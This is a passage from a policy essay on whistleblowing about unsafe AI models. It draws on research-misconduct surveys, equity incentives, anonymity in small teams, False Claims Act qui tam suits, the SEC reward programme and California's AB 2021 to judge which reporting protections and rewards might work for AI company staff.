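Equity can also discourage reports, even when nobody threatens the employee. If an engineer holds $1 million in company shares and her warning about an unsafe model lowers the company's value by 10%, she loses $100,000 even if her managers welcome the warning. Laws against retaliation don't cover that loss, because the company hasn't punished her.

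Evidence from financial fraud suggests that giving employees equity can discourage reporting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) compared American companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies that were not accused. The accused companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. Managers may have used the options to discourage reports. Employees who were profiting from the options may also have looked less hard for problems. Either explanation would worry a regulator of AI companies, where equity can make up about half of an engineer's pay.

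### How often scientists report what they see

The best survey of silence about misconduct in biomedicine is one that the Gallup Organization ran for ORI. In autumn 2005, Gallup wrote to 4,298 scientists who led NIH-funded research and asked what suspected misconduct they had seen in their departments over the past three academic years. It chose one scientist per department so that two colleagues would not describe the same incident. *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) gives the full results, and *Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008) summarises them in Nature.

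Of the 2,212 scientists who gave usable answers, 192 described 265 incidents. Two reviewers removed 64 that did not fit the federal definition of research misconduct, leaving 201 incidents described by 164 scientists. Someone had reported 58% of these to the institution, and nobody had reported 37%. It was unclear whether anyone had reported the rest.

Wells estimated that NIH-funded scientists might see about 2,325 such incidents a year, even if everyone who didn't answer the survey had seen nothing. At the survey's rates, witnesses would report about 1,350 of them and leave about 860 unreported. Yet ORI received an average of only 24 cases a year, according to Fisher (2008), in *Survey*. On these figures, far more incidents were reported to an institution but never reached ORI than were never reported at all.

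That comparison is imperfect because the incidents were only suspicions, and many would have turned out to be mistakes or too weak to pursue. The estimate also applies the survey's rate to about 155,000 scientists, many of whom work in the same departments and could have seen the same incident. Still, the gap is too large to close by encouraging witnesses to report without also improving how existing reports are handled.

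Incidents were reported more often when the scientist knew the procedure. Someone had reported 71% of incidents when the scientist had read the institution's misconduct policy, and 42% when the scientist had not. The figure was 70% when the scientist knew whom to tell, and 32% for the 22 who did not. Wells's figures do not prove that reading a policy makes people report, since a scientist who has decided to make an allegation will probably look up the rules first, but it is hard to make a report without knowing where to go.

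Survey respondents also suggested what would make people more likely to report. Protection for the reporter, including anonymity, was the most frequent suggestion, with 536 answers (19.6% of the total). Training was next, with 297.

About 94% of the scientists in the survey were senior, so it offers little evidence about technicians and students, who often see the raw data first and have more to lose. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* drew on researchers' own accounts and classified 124 cases in which they acted and 24 in which they did nothing. It counted only 30 of the 124 as successes. Twelve of those who took no action said they had feared personal consequences. One doctoral student wrote that "there is no going against my boss", and that the university had always covered for the boss.

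*NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* surveyed young scientists who had held US National Science Foundation fellowships. Fewer than one in three said they would report misconduct, and more than half did not know whether they would do anything. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of a misconduct case in their field.

### What happened to those who reported

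*Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995), a Research Triangle Institute study commissioned by ORI, surveyed 68 people who had made misconduct allegations. More than two-thirds had suffered some consequence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity*. Two in five had faced a counter-accusation or pressure to drop the allegation, one in four had been shunned by colleagues, and one in five had lost research support. These consequences usually came during the investigation, when the institution was supposed to be protecting the whistleblowers.

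Online Ethics Center's *Topics* reports that about 10% of the whistleblowers surveyed suffered severe consequences, such as dismissal. Yet fewer than 18% of those whose careers suffered most said they would be unwilling to report again. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only people who had come forward. It missed anyone who kept quiet because they expected to lose their job, and those people may have judged their own risk correctly.

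False or mistaken allegations also harm the accused. In a companion study of 54 researchers whom investigators had cleared, 39% said the allegation had damaged their careers, and 17% described serious effects. Any measure that makes reporting easier will also expose more innocent people to an investigation, so the accused need confidentiality as much as the reporter does.

By the time the same institute studied the subject again, confidentiality had become so strict that ORI could no longer supply a list of people who had made allegations. For *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*, Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) therefore interviewed the officials who receive allegations, at 102 of the 141 institutions they approached. Of the 77 officials who had dealt with an allegation, 90.9% said the most recent person to make one had given a name, and 7.8% said the person had stayed anonymous.

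Scientists may have had several reasons for rarely using the anonymity they wanted. Many allegations are so specific that they reveal who made them, and an official can ask a named witness for more evidence. People who would have reported only anonymously may not have reported at all. Greene and colleagues found weak evidence of this among 11 officials who had met only people considering an allegation. Six of the 11 described someone in a junior post, compared with about a quarter of the 77. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the accounts of students who felt unable to challenge a professor.

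### What AI staff have said

No results comparable to the biomedical ones are available from 2025 or 2026 surveys of AI insiders. AIWI is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they know. A report is due, but AIWI had published no findings by early December 2026.

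The survey's design shows how hard it is to verify anonymous respondents. AIWI does not ask for names and makes every question optional, including the one about the employer. To exclude outsiders, it relies partly on where it recruits and on trivial questions that only staff could answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its web page, but its list of checks includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The checks may be harmless, but a cautious engineer could reasonably ask for an explanation before taking part.

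Until the results appear, the evidence consists of interviews and known cases. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, is based partly on interviews with current and former staff. It reports that many do not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One insider said they were "not well-informed" about the company's procedures. The biomedical survey found something similar, but the appeal's supporters had a reason to highlight such answers.

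AIWI has also collected 22 cases from AI and other large technology companies. In six of them the person is publicly named, and all six tried an internal channel first. Journalists reported the other 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 without naming the insiders, and six of those concerned OpenAI. AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies to check them. We cannot estimate from these cases how many AI staff stay silent.

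### Can anyone stay anonymous in a team of ten?

An anonymous hotline hides an employee's name but not the facts that point to her, and the more useful her report is, the more of those facts it contains. Suppose ten people are testing a model, and one tells an authority that the team left out the worst results. If only six of them opened the results file, and only three of those six attended the meeting where the team decided to omit the results, the company's list of possible names shrinks from ten to three. If one of the three had objected in a message the day before, the company can identify her.

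AI companies can quickly narrow down who might have disclosed information. According to AIWI, in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The tool compared this material with news stories containing leaks to find out who had access to the information. Companies have legitimate reasons to trace leaks, and AIWI's account concerns leaks to the press, not reports to regulators. But a company could use the same kind of tool to trace an employee who reported to a regulator, if it learned what the report contained.

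An experiment in a very different workplace suggests that deniability might help people report. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and tested several ways of asking workers about harassment by telephone. In one version, the computer recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a manager who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it. The workers knew this. Compared with direct questioning, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Removing the names of workers' teams from the data made no significant difference.

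With this method, each of the ten testers would answer yes or no to whether the team hid a serious result, and the computer would randomly change one in five of the "no" answers to "yes". If one tester says yes and nine say no, the expected number of recorded complaints is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Someone who picked one of the complaints at random would, more often than not, pick a tester who had answered no. Over many teams, an authority could subtract the expected number of false complaints to estimate how common the problem was.

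But the authority would not learn which result the team had hidden, and it could not safely accuse any one team. The method suits a regular survey of safety staff better than an urgent warning. For a warning, anonymity in a small team depends mostly on how the authority uses the report. It could demand the records of every recent test instead of the one the engineer mentioned, or send the same request to several companies. Either would take longer, and the authority may not have time if the model is about to go on sale.

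Anonymity can also weaken a later legal claim. If the company guesses which employee made the report and gives another reason for dismissing her, she will have to show that it knew or suspected she was the source. Someone who reports under her own name can use her letter to prove this.

### Does legal protection bring more reports, or more false ones?

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran a laboratory experiment on whistleblower protection in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could break the rules and dismiss unproductive workers, workers could report their employers truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors chose whether to investigate. When workers could get protection just by claiming to believe their employer had broken the rules, they made more true reports but also more false ones, partly to avoid dismissal. Prosecutors then had less reason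 to investigate, which weakened employers' incentive to follow the rules. Requiring facts to support the report reduced these effects.

This result supports the companies' worry that an employee who expects to lose her job could report a danger first and then claim retaliation. But the participants who made false reports did so knowingly. In an AI company, the harder case is an engineer who has honestly misread a test. A rule that protected her only if she proved right would discourage sincere warnings along with invented ones. The "reasonable belief" tests in most whistleblower laws fall between the experiment's two versions, since they require some factual basis but still protect employees who make an honest mistake.

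In a field study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees reported more workplace safety violations after US states increased unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost when a worker is dismissed. The benefits were unrelated to whistleblower law, so the rise in reports is unlikely to reflect a campaign to encourage them. The result suggests that fear of losing income keeps some people from reporting. It may apply less to well-paid AI engineers, since unemployment benefits would replace little of their pay, than to contractors who label data or test models for an hourly wage.

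Laws that promise compensation can disappoint people who rely on them. Moberly (2007) examined the claims employees made under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in its first three years and found that only 3.6% won at the first stage, before Labor Department investigators. Judges inside the department ruled for 6.5% of those who appealed. Some of the losing claims were surely weak, but Gitau and colleagues note that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress later amended the Act to cover these employees.

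Protection also seems to have done little to reduce the fear of reprisal in the US government. According to *Blowing The Whistle*, about a third of federal employees who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report also perceived threats or reprisals. The proportion was the same in 1992 and 2010, although federal staff had strong legal protection on paper throughout. However, the surveys found that saving lives mattered more than personal consequences in whether people said they would report. People may act differently when they face a real decision, but many known whistleblowers also give moral reasons.

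### How a qui tam suit works

The False Claims Act, a US law that dates from the Civil War, pays people for information about fraud against the federal government. Under its qui tam procedure, a private person, called a relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered.

1. The relator files the suit in federal court under seal, so the defendant does not know about it, and gives the Justice Department the evidence.
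2. The department investigates. The seal lasts 60 days, but judges often extend it for years.
3. If the department takes over the case and recovers money, the relator normally receives 15 to 25%. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receives 25 to 30% of anything recovered.
4. The defendant owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University, sued Duke in this way. He alleged that a research technician had faked data from experiments on mouse lungs and that the university had used the data in grant applications and progress reports. The government did not take over the case. In March 2019 Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle the allegations, which concerned 30 grants from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency.

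Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement, and the government kept $78.75 million. If the Justice Department had taken over, his share would have been between $16.9 million (15%) and $28.1 million (25%). He therefore gained at least $5.6 million by continuing without it, but he risked losing after years of litigation. Because losses are tripled, a loss of only $37.5 million would have been enough to cost the university $112.5 million, before any penalties.

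The ordinary misconduct procedure would have paid him nothing. The settlement mainly concerned what Duke owed, so a university that ignores a technician's warning and keeps applying for grants risks having to pay a large sum as well as losing future funding.

The Act can do this because somebody took public money by deception. The relator sues over the government's loss, and without that loss there are no damages to triple or share. The deception must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016).

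Suppose a company sells an AI model to a federal agency for $20 million and falsely certifies that it ran the safety tests in the contract. If the model was worthless to the agency without those tests, the loss would be $20 million, the company would owe three times that, or $60 million, and an engineer who exposed the fraud could receive between $9 million and $18 million. If the company instead released the same untested model to the public, far more people would be at risk, but the engineer would have no qui tam suit because the government would have paid nothing.

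National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) describes an existing programme similar to the first example. The Justice Department's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative pursues contractors that fail to meet government information security requirements. An AI company that sold to a defence agency and neglected the security it had promised could face such a case, even if it had obeyed every AI law.

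In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the procedure unconstitutionally lets private people exercise the government's power. The case went to appeal. Other courts have rejected that argument.

### Who responds to rewards?

In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often earn rewards through qui tam suits, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign that the stronger incentives led to more frivolous suits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

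In 82% of cases where the employee's name became public, the employee was fired, left under pressure, or had their job changed for the worse. A reward may therefore serve partly as insurance against losing a career.

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 relators in federal fraud cases against drug companies that settled between 2001 and 2009. Of the 22 who had worked for the accused company, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The relators cited personal integrity, public safety, justice and fear of being blamed for the fraud themselves as motives, and said the prospect of a reward had not motivated them. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but most thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Thirteen described health problems caused by stress.

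People may not want to tell an interviewer that they acted for money, and the researchers spoke only to relators whose cases had succeeded. But even if a reward motivates no one, it can make reporting affordable. Lawyers often take such cases for a share of the proceeds, so a person with no savings can hire one. An employee who wants to report for moral reasons may also need to know that her family can pay its mortgage.

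Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made participants more likely to report a law-breaking manager and did not substantially weaken their other motives. Feldman and Lobel (2010) gave about 2,000 American employees different versions of a workplace scenario. Rewards had the most effect when people found the misconduct only mildly offensive. When they found it morally outrageous, money was often unnecessary, and a small reward could be less effective than none. A token payment might therefore insult AI safety staff who think they are preventing a disaster, but that is a guess based on other people's reactions.

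Appeals court rulings have also made qui tam claims more profitable in some parts of the United States than in others. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared these areas and found that stronger incentives led to more suits, and that the government joined or settled a larger share of them. If rewards mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

The SEC's programme rewards whistleblowers without relying on private suits. Anyone may send the agency original information about a securities violation, anonymously if a lawyer represents them. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person receives 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects. By September 2024 the programme had paid more than $2 billion.

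Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received in the 2024 financial year, so the total overstates how many people report. The agency can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards. It also tries to keep rewards from drawing reports away from companies' internal channels. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as if she had come to it on the day she reported internally.

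### Rewards from fines

An AI law could fund whistleblower awards in the same way, from the fines collected under it, at no cost to the public. In February 2026, California Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, which would do this for privacy, with the support of the state's privacy regulator (CalPrivacy, 2026). The regulator already receives about 150 consumer complaints a week. According to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026), it hoped that awards would attract more senior and technically skilled informants who can explain what a company's systems do, and an AI regulator would want such informants too.

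| | False Claims Act | SEC programme | AB 2021 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened? | Fraud that cost the federal government money | A securities violation | A breach of California's privacy law |
| Who brings the case? | The Justice Department or the whistleblower | The SEC | The privacy regulator |
| Share for the whistleblower | 15 to 30% | 10 to 30%, if penalties exceed 1 million dollars | 15 to 33% |
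| Anonymous? | The suit starts under seal, but the name usually comes out | Yes, through a lawyer | Yes, through a lawyer who has verified the person's identity |

The bill's text, in CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026), would first have set aside 5% of any fine for privacy grants. A $1 million fine would leave $950,000, of which the whistleblower would receive between $142,500 and $313,500. The lawyer would have had to certify the whistleblower's identity under penalty of perjury, so the regulator could trust that the informant was real without learning who it was. This would address the problem that AIWI faces with its survey.

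According to National Law Review, employers object that staff could send sensitive information to the state while the company was already fixing the problem, and that even compliance staff could seek a reward. Employers might also hesitate to discipline someone for unrelated reasons after that person had made a baseless report. The SEC's rules partly address these concerns by normally requiring compliance staff to report internally and wait 120 days before they can claim an award. AB 2021 contained no such waiting period, though the regulator could have considered a prompt internal report when it set the award.

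The bill did not become law. The Assembly sent it to two committees on 2 March, and CalMatters still showed it in committee on 1 November. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded no amendments in July. California's legislators can't normally pass bills after 31 August in the second year of a session. This session ended on 30 November, so Schiavo would have to introduce the bill again.

The same formula would work poorly with SB 53. Its largest fine, 1 million dollars per violation, would bring a whistleblower at most 313,500 dollars, less than a year's pay for many AI engineers and a fraction of the equity some of them hold. The EU's whistleblower tool for AI offers no reward, but a scheme based on the EU's fines could pay much more. The maximum fine for a company with 10 billion euros in annual turnover is 300 million euros, and 15% of that is 45 million.

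Larger fines would not solve a more basic problem, which is that rewards funded by penalties go to people who expose a violation and usually grow with the harm. An engineer who persuades a regulator to stop an unsafe test before it starts may prevent the violation, leaving no fine from which to pay her.
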